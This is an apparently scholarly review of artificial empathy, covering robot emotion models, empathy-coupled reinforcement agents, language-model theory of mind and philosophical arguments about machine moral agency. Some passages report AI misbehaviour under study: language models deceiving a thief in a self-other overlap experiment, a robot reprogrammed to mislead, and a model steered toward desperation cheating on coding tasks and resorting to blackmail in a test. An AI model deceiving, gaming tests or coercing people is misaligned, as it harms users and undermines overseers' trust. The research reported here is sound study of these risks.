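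Imagine-other does more to keep attention on the other person, and people who do it usually feel concern. But most people seem to feel that concern without trying, and the torturer and the swindler show that imagining someone's feelings doesn't create concern in people who lack it. Imagine-other is most useful when the other person shows no visible distress. The co-worker who knows of his colleague's loss before she does can imagine how she will feel and arrange for a friend to be with her when she hears the news.

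## Machines built with each kind of empathy

In 2017, Charisi and colleagues wrote that artificial systems already had rudimentary perceptual empathy, and that they knew of no attempt to build imaginative empathy. Their references give the first claim less support than it seems. They credit Paul Ekman with implementing perceptual empathy as an "affect program", but Ekman is a psychologist who built no robot, and the 1992 work they cite is about basic human emotions. Two other references, by Balconi and Bortolotti and by Rizzolatti and Fabbri-Destro, are about empathy and mirror neurons in living brains. Only Maja Matarić's is about machines, and her humanoids learned to imitate movements, which a robot can do without anything corresponding to a feeling.

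Engineers have since built many more systems of both kinds. Below, words like "pain" and "hunger" refer to variables in a program, and whether any machine feels anything is a separate question. In this sense, a system can have at most the working structure of empathy: a state that plays the part of the feeling, the right sort of cause for that state, and some record of whose feeling it is.

### From a frown to an internal state

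Many robots and animated characters that respond to people's emotions have a three-part design. One part detects an emotion or its cause from video, sound or touch, a controller chooses a response, and a third part expresses it through the face, voice or posture. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, trace this design to the perception-action model that Preston and de Waal proposed for animals. *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (2023) describes the simpler versions as recognising, representing and expressing emotion. It also mentions a module for regulating emotion, which depends on telling self from other. More complex versions add theory of mind and appraisal (working out what an event means for someone's goals).

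Such a machine is a candidate for perceptual empathy only because it has a representation between what it perceives and what it does. Suppose a camera detects a frown, the program lowers a stored mood value from 0.5 to 0.2, and the low value makes the robot hang its head. The mood value stands in for the matching feeling, and it can affect other behaviour too, such as how soon the robot gives up on a puzzle. If an engineer instead programmed the robot to hang its head whenever the camera detected a frown, the gesture would look the same, but the robot would have no matching state. According to Lim and Yalçin, deep neural networks now often link perception to behaviour directly, without a separate controller.

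The user studies that Lim and Yalçin review mostly measured how much people liked these machines. People who played a card game against a character called MAX found it odd that it cheered when they won, but they found a version without emotions the most irritating. People perceived affective empathy in another character, M-Path, from its facial expressions alone. A machine's facial expressions can be controlled directly by camera input, so these impressions don't show which kind of empathy it has.

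In 2015, Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno went further by tying a robot's emotional states to its physical condition. In Lim's proposal, a low battery corresponds to hunger and an overheated motor to feeling too hot. Many robots already respond to such states. For example, a robot vacuum returns to its charger. Lim and Okuno added a central component, modelled on the insula, which marks bodily states as good or bad and connects them with what the robot sees and hears. Human caregivers expressed praise, prohibition, comfort and attention-seeking, and the robot learned to associate these expressions with its own states. Heyes thinks babies learn emotional matching in a similar way.

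A robot of this kind could enter its own "distressed" state when it hears a distressed voice. This response has the structure of perceptual empathy in the loose sense of the 2017 paper. But the design, as Lim and Yalçin describe it, does not track whose distress it is, so under the stricter definition the response is emotional contagion.

### Sharing a partner's hunger

None of these designs shows whether a shared state would lead a machine to help. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested this with simulated agents that must maintain their own energy. Each agent has a drive, *D*, which measures how far its energy is from a healthy level. The agent learns by trial and error, and its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in *D*, so it earns reward for becoming less hungry but not for staying full.

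To make one agent's hunger matter to another, Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to the agent's own:

*D* = *D*(own) + *w* × *D*(partner)

The number *w* sets how much the partner's hunger counts. Because the drives are added, the agent's reward is its own gain plus *w* times its partner's gain. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit by sharing food and its partner gains 4. The reward for sharing is then −1 + 4*w*, which is positive only if *w* is greater than 0.25. The reward is −1 when *w* is 0, and 1 when *w* is 0.5, the value Yoshida and Man used.

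Their first experiment is modeled on a study by de Waal in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

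Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first had no access to the Partner's energy. The second could observe it, which they call cognitive empathy. The third could not observe it, but the Partner's drive was coupled to the Possessor's, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both. Only the two coupled versions learned to share and kept both agents going for long. The version that could only observe the Partner's energy did no better than the one with no access to it.

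That result was inevitable because, with no coupling, the Possessor's reward depends only on its own energy. Passing food can never increase that reward, however much the Possessor knows about the Partner. The experiment illustrates the difference between knowing about a need and being moved by it, but it could not have shown that knowledge alone is ever enough to make the Possessor pass food.

Of the two coupled versions, the one that couldn't observe the Partner passed food very often, whether the Partner needed it or not. The one with both kinds of access passed it mainly when the Partner was low. An agent needs to know the Partner's state because the better action depends on it. In this environment, having low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive, and the Partner's drive counts half as much as the Possessor's in the combined drive. If the Possessor is high and the Partner low, passing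 the food lowers the combined drive by 1.47. It also exposes the Possessor to a 10% risk of becoming low, which adds 0.29 to its drive on average. If both are high, each faces the same 10% risk without food, so eating is the better choice for that step because the Possessor's drive counts more.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two environments where agents move around. In one, an accident can leave either agent unable to move, and the other can then fetch food and revive it.

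These agents have neither kind of empathy, strictly defined. The simulator passes one agent's energy value to the other, so neither agent perceives a sign of hunger or imagines being hungry. The coupled agent without observation is closest to contagion, because its drive rises without any indication that the extra hunger is the Partner's.

These environments also give the agent no way to stop the Partner's hunger from affecting it except by feeding the Partner. In Batson's experiment with Elaine, students who could leave without helping often did. A similar test for machines would give the Possessor a third action that blocks the Partner's signal. If blocking carried no penalty, it would score better than sharing food under the formula, because it would remove the Partner's whole contribution to *D* at no risk. So the coupling leads the agent to help as a way of relieving its own distress.

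### Reading hunger in a face

The follow-up paper, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), replaced the direct access with expressions. Each agent displays five numbers, a sort of face, computed from its energy by a fixed formula that all agents share. The Possessor compares its own face with its own energy to learn a "decoder" that estimates energy from a face. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's face and adds the estimated hunger to its own drive, again with *w* at 0.5.

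The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in an environment where the Possessor has to carry food along a row of five squares. The agents in the first and third columns received the decoded estimate as an observation.

| | Observing only | Coupled only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 342 | 2,147 | 2,812 |
| Untrained decoder | 295 | 1,628 | 1,182 |

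With both coupling and observation, training the decoder clearly helped. With coupling alone, the 95% confidence intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap. Even an untrained decoder, which produces arbitrary estimates, led to far longer survival than observation without coupling, so long survival is weak evidence that an agent has read its partner's need correctly. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and could not fully explain it. It didn't happen in the food-passing task, so they suspect that it has to do with energy being a continuous quantity in this environment.

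The agents with both coupling and observation come close to perceptual empathy. They perceive a sign that raises their own drive, and a separate input represents the partner's energy as distinct from their own. The process also resembles Hume's account of sympathy, with a larger *w* corresponding to greater nearness and kinship.

The decoder works only because all the agents express hunger in the same way. If the Partner used a different formula to express hunger, the Possessor would misread it, as a colleague may misread an autistic woman who mourns her friend in a flat voice.

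### Artificial pain and mirror neurons

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to reproduce how the brain might come to match other people's pain. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, begin with artificial pain, which they base on prediction errors. A robot estimates the state of its body and predicts what its camera and joint sensors should register. Damage makes the predictions fail. In simplified form, with *s* for the actual reading, *x* for the estimated body state, *g*(*x*) for the predicted reading and *m* for the state the robot expected in advance, the error is:

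½(*s* − *g*(*x*))² + ½(*x* − *m*)²

If a robot predicts a reading of 10 and gets 10, the first term is 0. If its arm has been bent and it gets 14 instead, the term is ½ × 4², or 8.

The network then learns to match the pain of others in four steps:

1. Pain causes the agent to make a visible or audible expression of pain.
2. It perceives its own expression while making it.
3. Because the units for making and perceiving the expression are active together, the connection between them becomes stronger.
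4. When another agent makes the same expression, the perception activates the agent's own expression units and, through them, its pain units.

Some units in the network therefore behave like mirror neurons, although nobody designed them to. Others are active when the agent makes the expression itself but not when it only watches, so their activity indicates whose pain it is. Feng and colleagues call this the basis for telling self from other, and used the model to make agents rescue their companions in a grid world.

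This system follows the strict definition of perceptual empathy most closely of all those described here. It has a state of its own, a matching state triggered by a perceived sign, and a signal that distinguishes the two. It models one emotion, in a very simple world whose inhabitants all express pain in the same way.

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's later model. In this model, empathic distress suppresses a simulated dopamine signal. The agent learns to restore the signal by doing whatever ends the other's distress. Zhao and colleagues report altruistic behaviour in a rescue task, in interactions between robots, and in a version of the snowdrift game, where players are like drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like someone else to shovel but would rather shovel alone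 than stay stuck.

They also added inhibitory neurons to vary how strongly the agents empathised, and found that more empathic agents were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to help. They point out that this agrees with psychological experiments on people. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the inhibitory neurons regulate the signal that makes helping rewarding. When interests conflict, the agents consistently prefer altruism, partly because of empathy and partly because the designers took altruism from moral philosophy as a basic principle and built that rule into the feedback the agents learn from.

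### Making self and other alike

Other researchers look for shared representations in ordinary neural networks. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of 17 units each, controlling a character that can help a partner called Toad. Three units in the first layer behave like mirror neurons, and two others distinguish the character's own situation from Toad's. All five feed into a single unit in the second layer, which drives the decision to help. The paper interprets this as a functional analogue of affective empathy, because the network seems to process Toad's distress partly through the same channels as the character's own. This mixture of shared and separating units fits perceptual empathy better than contagion. But a diagram of connection strengths shows only how a signal could travel, and testing whether the shared units cause the helping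 requires switching them off.

In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried to create such overlap deliberately, in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They gave language models pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or someone else, and trained the models so that both sentences produced more similar internal activity. The idea was that a model would be less likely to deceive others if it represented them much as it represents itself.

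In the main test, a man wants to steal something and asks the model which room to go to. One room contains a cheap object and the other an expensive one that the model is supposed to protect. Sending him to the cheap object counted as deception. After the training, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a small model, Mistral 7B. In two larger models, they fell from 100% to 9.3% in one and 2.7% in the other.

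The training clearly changed how the models answered, but it is doubtful that it gave them empathy. It matched representations of who wants or does what, not of feelings, and it blurred the difference between self and other that perceptual empathy depends on. The test is also strange for a moral agent, because someone who felt for the owner of the expensive object would have good reason to mislead the thief.

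### Robots that look ahead for others

Alan Winfield, a co-author of the 2017 paper, had already built a robot that was a step toward imaginative empathy. In 2014 he, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu described a small wheeled robot that had to cross an arena with a hole in it. Other robots, standing in for people, were also moving around and might fall in. The first robot carried a simulation of the arena, itself and the others. Before acting, it simulated each of its possible next moves and scored the results for itself and for them. If one of them was heading for the hole, the first robot could move into its path to make it turn away.

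This worked well when one "person" was in danger, but with two, the robot kept re-running its simulation and sometimes changed course on the way. In 14 of 33 trials, both fell in. Charisi and colleagues cite these experiments as an application of Asimov's laws of robotics and don't connect them with imaginative empathy. They were right not to, because the robot predicted where the others would go, not how anything would seem to them, much as a person might foresee a vase falling off a shelf.

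Later work by Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield shows that a robot can have such foresight without being kind. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), a robot could predict whether a person playing a guessing game was about to choose wrongly, and warn her. They then changed how the program calculated a single value, which made the robot compete with her or mislead her instead. The robot ran the same simulation in each case, just as the decent person and the skilled torturer can both imagine what someone else will feel.

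### The child in the vat

Zeng's group has come closer to imaginative empathy. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) presented a model that used theory of mind to help other agents avoid danger. Its successor, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), takes its setting from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a valuable vat to save a child who has fallen in. A simulated agent moves through a small grid with walls, vats and a goal. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step, but gets no points for rescuing anyone or leaving vats intact. If it walks into a vat, it stays trapped until the episode ends.

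The agent learns how good different situations are by imagining that it had other goals. The program generates many sets of random rewards, and the agent uses its real experience to estimate how much reward it could get from each situation under each set. On average, situations that leave many possibilities open get higher estimates. In a simplified version, each square has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck on one square gets 0.5 on average, while one that can choose the best of nine gets 0.9. Being in a vat is therefore bad under almost any goal.

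To decide whether to smash a vat with a person inside, the agent applies these estimates to the person's position. It compares how well off it would be there if the vat were smashed with how well off it would be if nothing happened. Its reward includes the average difference, multiplied by a weight. A second term penalises the agent for closing off possibilities, which discourages it from breaking vats unnecessarily.

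The table shows how often the agent rescued the trapped person near the end of training, compared with an agent that learned only from the goal and the penalty for each step.

| Setting | Goal and steps only | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied vat on the way to the goal | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Occupied vat off to one side | 0% | 99.8% |
| Walls around, occupied vat near the shortest route | 0.3% | 99.5% |
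| Several vats, rescue requires a detour | 3.5% | 99.7% |

In the first row, the agent without any concern for others rescued nearly everyone because it was smashing the vat to get through, so a high rescue rate alone is not evidence of concern. The difference appeared only in the agents' use of a detour. When nobody was trapped in a vat on the direct route, the full model left 99.2% of the vats standing, compared with 3.8% for the simpler agent.

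Tong and colleagues also tested an older method, Empathy DQN, in which the agent judges another's position by its own current goal. The agent rescued people who were close to its route but did poorly when it had to make a detour. Tong and colleagues argue that Empathy DQN fails when two agents want different things, and that using random goals avoids this problem.

This is simulation in the philosophers' sense, because the agent uses its own learned evaluations to model what a situation means for someone else. It is imagine-self, because the agent estimates how good the vat would be for itself. Averaging over many goals makes the estimate less self-centred, but the agent still does not learn what this particular person wants. If a hermit had climbed into the vat for some peace, the agent would still smash it. The surgeon misjudges his contented deaf patient in the same way. The agent also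 represents the person's options rather than any feeling, so it takes the person's perspective but lacks the feeling that would make this empathy.

### Predicting a partner and caring about one

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from concern more sharply. Its agents are based on active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions by how well the expected outcomes fit their preferences and how much they expect to learn. Two agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

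Each agent predicts its partner's next move. The more advanced version keeps many hypotheses about how cooperative, ready to reciprocate, consistent and caring the partner is, and gives more weight to those that fit the partner's moves. A separate number, λ, sets how much the partner's points count. The agent values an outcome at (1 − λ) times its own points plus λ times its partner's.

This is equivalent to the coupling formula with *w* equal to λ/(1 − λ). Against a partner who is certain to defect, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and brings the partner 4, as in the earlier example, so it favors cooperating when *w* exceeds 0.25, or when λ exceeds 0.2. Against a partner who is certain to cooperate, it gives up 2 points and brings the partner 3, so it favors cooperating only when λ exceeds 0.4. Oddly, an agent with λ at 0.3 would therefore cooperate with a defector but not with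 a cooperator.

The simulations fit these thresholds. When both agents used the advanced prediction and had the same λ, they cooperated in the following share of rounds:

| λ | Both cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% |

Better prediction helped a little near the threshold, raising mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% at a λ of 0.4 against a caring partner. But pairs of agents with λ at 0 never both cooperated, with or without the advanced prediction, while pairs with λ at 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner and valuing the partner's welfare are separate abilities, and that cooperation needs the valuing.

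Their conclusion holds for agents that look only one move ahead, as these did. Such an agent always earns more points for itself by defecting, whatever it predicts its partner will do. But a selfish agent that looks two moves ahead can earn more by cooperating if its partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move. If the partner is about to cooperate, the agent earns 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating and then defecting, and only 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting twice. If it recalculates each round, it will keep cooperating. Albarracin and colleagues tested planning only in agents that cared somewhat (λ at 0.3). Against tit-for-tat, looking two moves ahead instead of one raised these agents' cooperation from 47% to 95%. So planning ahead can sometimes lead an agent to cooperate without concern for its partner, as long as the partner can retaliate.

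Concern for others can also leave an agent open to exploitation. When an agent with λ at 0.6 played a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and ended up almost 5 points behind per round. It could predict the defection, but its fixed λ gave it no reason to stop cooperating. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness with agents that give others part of their rewards and adjust how much they give according to the relationships they learn about. This protects the generous agent, but it also builds in the partiality for which Prinz and Bloom criticise human empathy.

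Despite their paper's title, Albarracin and colleagues say that λ stands for empathic concern and that they don't model shared feeling. The perspective-taking is also more limited than it sounds. Each agent models its partner with the same structure it uses to model itself, which suggests simulation, but separate modules make the predictions from the partner's past moves. Under the definitions used here, these agents can predict their partners and have concern for them, but they have neither kind of empathy.

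### What language models know about other minds

Language models are the most capable machines for answering questions about other people's perspectives, though nobody designed them for empathy. Lim and Yalçin write that, unlike the older robots, these models learn empathic dialogue from huge amounts of text instead of following a theory, and often lack the control that a theory-based design gives.

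The early dispute was about false-belief stories like the one with Sally's marble. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories could make the preceding model fail. In one story, a person looks at a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model still answered that they believed it contained chocolate. It seemed to recognise the type of story without following what the person could see.

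By 2025, models were doing better than most people on some standard tests of emotional intelligence. Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six models five of these tests, which ask, for instance, what someone in a given situation probably feels or how best to respond. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people who had taken the tests earlier.

Models do worse on tests that require using such knowledge. Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories with a fact that one character can't know. In one, a woman in a supermarket picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. GPT-4o almost always recognised that such characters were unaware of the problem. But it correctly predicted what they would do, such as pay for the can, only about half the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only about 15% of the time.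 It tended to blame characters for ignoring something they could not have known. Newer models that reason step by step did better, but they were also worse at judging behaviour than at recognising ignorance.

This failure is serious for moral judgment because fair blame depends on seeing the situation as the other person saw it. Young children make a similar mistake with false-belief stories, except that GPT-4o could state what the woman didn't know and still didn't apply it.

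Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks miss this problem. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to that person sensibly. For example, a model may predict that its opponent in rock, paper, scissors will play rock again and still fail to play paper consistently. In another 2025 study, Jared Moore and colleagues asked people and models to persuade someone by revealing the right facts. People did better than the model o1-preview when they had to find out what their target already knew and wanted, but o1-preview did better when this information was given.

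The models in these studies are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman (2025) think the disagreement about what the tests measure persists because some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them in the same way. A model could pass every test of whether its answers match people's by using a vast stock of generalisations about how people behave, which would amount to what the theory theorists describe.

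Whether a language model has imaginative empathy depends on that distinction. High scores show cognitive empathy in the broad sense, but they can't show that a model puts itself in anyone's place, still less that it comes to share a feeling by doing so. To establish either, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

### Emotions inside a language model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports patterns of activity in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions, such as fear or calm. The patterns appeared wherever an emotion was relevant, whether in a story or in a conversation, and they influenced what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks or to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. The researchers call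 these states "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply that the model experiences anything.

These states are a better candidate for a shared feeling than anything a questionnaire could reveal, because they affect behaviour as emotions do. If a user describes a frightening diagnosis and the pattern for fear becomes active, the model has a state that matches the user's fear. According to the study, the model also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, which might provide a basic record of whose emotion is whose.

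But matching activity can mislead in machines as it did in brain scans. The pattern for fear may become active only because the model needs the concept of fear to continue the text, as a novelist thinks about fear while describing a frightened character. To show that the model has empathy, researchers would have to find that the user's fear changes what the model does as its own functional fear would, and that the model still treats the fear as the user's. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the empathy was perceptual or imaginative. The user's words are signs of feeling, but they also describe a situation to imagine, and a language model doesn't see the user's face, which could separate the two.

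## Whether empathy would make a machine a moral agent

Suppose engineers built a care robot more capable than any existing system. It would recognise pain in anyone's voice, enter a matching state of its own, keep track of whose pain it was, and work out how the situation looked to that person. One night an old man falls in his bathroom and groans, and the robot calls an ambulance.

The robot clearly behaved well. It is less clear whether it made a moral judgement, meaning that it took the man's pain as a reason to help him. We can also ask whether it is morally responsible, so that people could fairly have blamed it for ignoring him. The answers can differ, since a smoke alarm behaves well without judging anything, and a four-year-old can judge that hitting is wrong long before anyone holds her fully responsible for it.

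### Grades of moral agent

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four grades of ethical agent. The table roughly follows Misselhorn's explanation of them in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022). The chatbot example comes from another of her essays, *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022).

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its behaviour has good or bad effects | a digital watch that reminds its owner of appointments |
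| Implicit ethical agent | Its design reflects moral values | an alarm that warns pilots when they fly too low |
| Explicit ethical agent | It recognises morally relevant information and decides on that basis | a chatbot that notices when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about things) | an adult human being |

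Misselhorn doubts that the watch and the alarm are agents at all, because whatever is moral about them comes from their users and designers. She compares explicit agents to a chess program, which takes in the position, works out which moves are legal and picks a promising one. Its programmers can't predict its move or play as well as it does. A chatbot that detects signs of a crisis and decides what to do processes moral information in a similar way. Misselhorn concludes that some artificial systems are moral agents in a basic, functional sense, though not full moral agents.

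She calls the states that guide such a system quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. They function like beliefs and desires, but the system experiences nothing, and its symbols have meaning only because programmers and users give it to them. She therefore thinks that functional moral agency depends on human interpretation. On her view, if people died out while the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, whereas the last surviving human would still be one. This seems too strong. A chess program running in an empty building would go on evaluating positions as before, and if the chatbot's agency consists in how it processes information, it would remain an agent even with nobody to help.

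Misselhorn argues that functional moral agents are not responsible for what they do, because responsibility requires free will and intentionality. She regards "agency without responsibility" as the central characteristic of AI systems.

### The argument from feeling

The care robot enters a state that matches the old man's pain, but it may not feel anything. In The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, Misselhorn writes that genuine empathy requires feeling what it is like to have the other's emotion. This suggests the following argument:

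1. Perceptual empathy includes having the same type of feeling as the other.
2. Having a feeling requires phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to have it.
3. The robot has no phenomenal consciousness.
4. So the robot does not have perceptual empathy and can at most imitate it.

Step 1 is part of Misselhorn's definition, and functionalists reject step 2. Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is about empathy, and it would extend to moral agency only if moral agents needed perceptual empathy, which Misselhorn denies. The argument also implies nothing about behaviour, since a robot that imitates empathy could call the ambulance just as quickly as one that has it.

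Step 3 is hard to check. Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, proposes treating an AI's behaviour as evidence of its mental states. One possible test is telling moral rules from conventional ones, which people with weak moral feelings are thought to be unable to do. But when offenders had no incentive to condemn everything, those with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, so a machine's success would be weak evidence of feeling. Language models also learn from text by people who have feelings. Suleyman points out in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* that people often write in the first person, so a model trained to predict their words will sound as if it had an inner life even if it has none.

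The argument may not apply to imaginative empathy on accounts that require only propositional imagination, which means supposing that something is the case. Without feeling cold or afraid, the robot could suppose that it was 85 and lying on cold tiles with a broken hip, and infer that it would want help and fear that nobody was coming. But a being without experiences could not picture the experience from the inside.

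Under the definition used here, a machine without feelings could not have imaginative empathy either, because imaginative empathy also ends in a shared feeling. It could still take someone's perspective, and on some views that is most of what moral judgement needs. Stueber thinks judgement depends on re-enacting people's reasons, which may involve little feeling. If he is right, such a machine might still be able to judge, provided it has aims of its own that imagined reasons could influence. Hume's and Slote's theories leave less room for this, because they treat moral approval as a feeling.

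### Whether a machine without feelings can have values

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) denies that beings without feelings can be moral agents. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, without knowing what aching arms feel like or wanting to relieve them.

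Véliz thinks that moral agents act for moral reasons, that doing so requires having values, and that only beings that feel can have values. For an algorithm, values are at most items on a list with numbers attached. She therefore thinks that moral agency requires sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and that Moor's explicit and full agents are one category. Sentience gives people a kind of internal laboratory, in which someone considering an act imagines its effects, remembers what pain is like, and flinches. This is close to imaginative empathy that draws on remembered feelings. Those feelings needn't exactly match the other person's, since someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour.

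Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use to think about the pain of others. A robot with this concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. It could then treat someone's pain as a reason. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home and injure a bystander, or a longer one and injure nobody. If he takes the longer route to avoid injuring the bystander, he responds to a moral reason. Semler thinks he could do this without feeling anything, so her robot would need only cognitive empathy.

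Semler also doubts that personal experience contributes as much to moral understanding as people assume. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression. Nobody can know what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Véliz can answer that all these people have felt some pain, and that even a little is enough for moral understanding. Semler accepts that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness. But she asks defenders of the sentience requirement to explain why some experience of pain should make such a difference.

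One possible explanation is that a person in pain doesn't have to be told that it is bad, whereas a robot could learn only that people call it bad. But from feeling pain, a person learns only that it is bad for *her*, and a torturer knows this too. Seeing someone else's pain as a reason to act requires more, and Véliz doesn't show that only a being that can feel could do it.

Véliz also has a practical worry that people who blame machines will stop blaming those who build and use them. Some expensive, low-quality American colleges use algorithms to find potential students in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithm cannot ask whether this is right or resign in protest, and punishing it would be only for show. This is a good reason not to hold such algorithms responsible, but it doesn't settle whether any machine could make a moral judgement.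 Misselhorn avoids the problem by granting machines a limited form of agency without responsibility. Véliz rejects this separation because she thinks being a moral agent simply means being responsible for one's moral actions.

Semler thinks that a being without consciousness could be responsible. She imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers the victim compensation. She sees no clear reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. She claims only that this is possible, and doesn't think simple chatbots qualify.

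### How much of the role is enough

Functionalists hold that a state is pain because of the role it plays. Damage to the body causes pain, and pain causes crying, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. On this view, the robot is in pain if one of its states plays this role, and it has empathy if the old man's groan puts it into a matching state that makes it help him.

How hard this is to achieve depends on how finely one describes the role. The simplest kind of functionalism that Misselhorn discusses describes a mind by a table of rules for what a machine does in each state. A crude version of empathy would need only two rules:

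- If the machine is calm and hears a groan, it calls for help and becomes distressed.
- If it is distressed and hears that help has arrived, it becomes calm.

A programmer could write this in a few minutes, and few people would call the result empathy. A nurse who hears a groan may also lose her concentration, remember her own father's illness and check on the patient more often afterwards. Other functionalists would require a machine's state to have all these effects, or to match human distress even at the level of neurons. Feng and colleagues' robot, whose "pain" is a prediction error, fits a crude description of pain but not a full one.

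The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers would make sense to Chinese readers outside, but he would understand none of them. If Searle is right, the robot could process groans correctly without understanding that anyone is in pain. Functionalists can reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese.

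Véliz makes a different objection, about behaviour. Programmers can't put moral reasons themselves into a machine, only proxies for them. If they tell it never to make people cry, it will refuse to vaccinate children. They can add an exception for vaccinations, but the next unexpected case will need another. Semler answers that a machine needn't follow a moral rulebook and could deliberate much as people do. Still, Véliz's objection applies well to a machine with only perceptual empathy, because signs of distress are a proxy too. Such a machine might stop a dentist from treating an infected tooth.

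### Judging by appearance

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, proposes judging robots by how they appear and perform, and leaving open what goes on inside them. People already judge each other this way, since nobody can look into another person's mind. A court relies on how a defendant appears and on a reconstruction of what happened to decide whether he acted freely, and people treat their friends as responsible without first proving that they are conscious. If a robot appeared to choose freely and to have moral sensitivity and imagination, people could justifiably regard it as a "virtual" moral agent with virtual responsibility. They could then blame it virtually, and the robot would only need to appear unhappy about the blame.

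He thought no robot of the time would pass this test, so people should blame the users and designers unless they could show that they were not responsible. It is harder to say that today's language models would fail, because they can discuss a dilemma at length and apologise convincingly. *Tool or Companion?* describes how users come to interpret simulated empathy as genuine.

But appearances are better evidence of feelings in people than in language models. If a friend sounds upset, the best explanation is usually that she is, but a language model's training on human writing may be enough to explain why it sounds upset. Coeckelbergh could accept this, since he makes no claim about what the model feels. His proposal then covers how people may treat a machine that seems moral, but not whether the machine makes moral judgments. It also does little to settle who is responsible in the ordinary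 sense. If the care robot ignored the old man's groans and then looked sorry, his family would still want an answer from the manufacturer or the care home.

### Whether a machine without feelings would be a sociopath

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) are more concerned with how machines will behave. In *Science Robotics*, they argue that current work on artificial empathy focuses on understanding feelings or displaying suitable responses, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. ("Sociopathic" here means much the same as "psychopathic".) A machine with only cognitive empathy would know what hurts people, but their pain would give it no reason to stop hurting them. They conclude that artificial agents need to have feelings and be vulnerable themselves.

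Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* explains how the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio hopes to give machines empathy. A machine would monitor variables that represent its own "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. To be empathic, the machine would then have to act as if harm to others were happening to itself.

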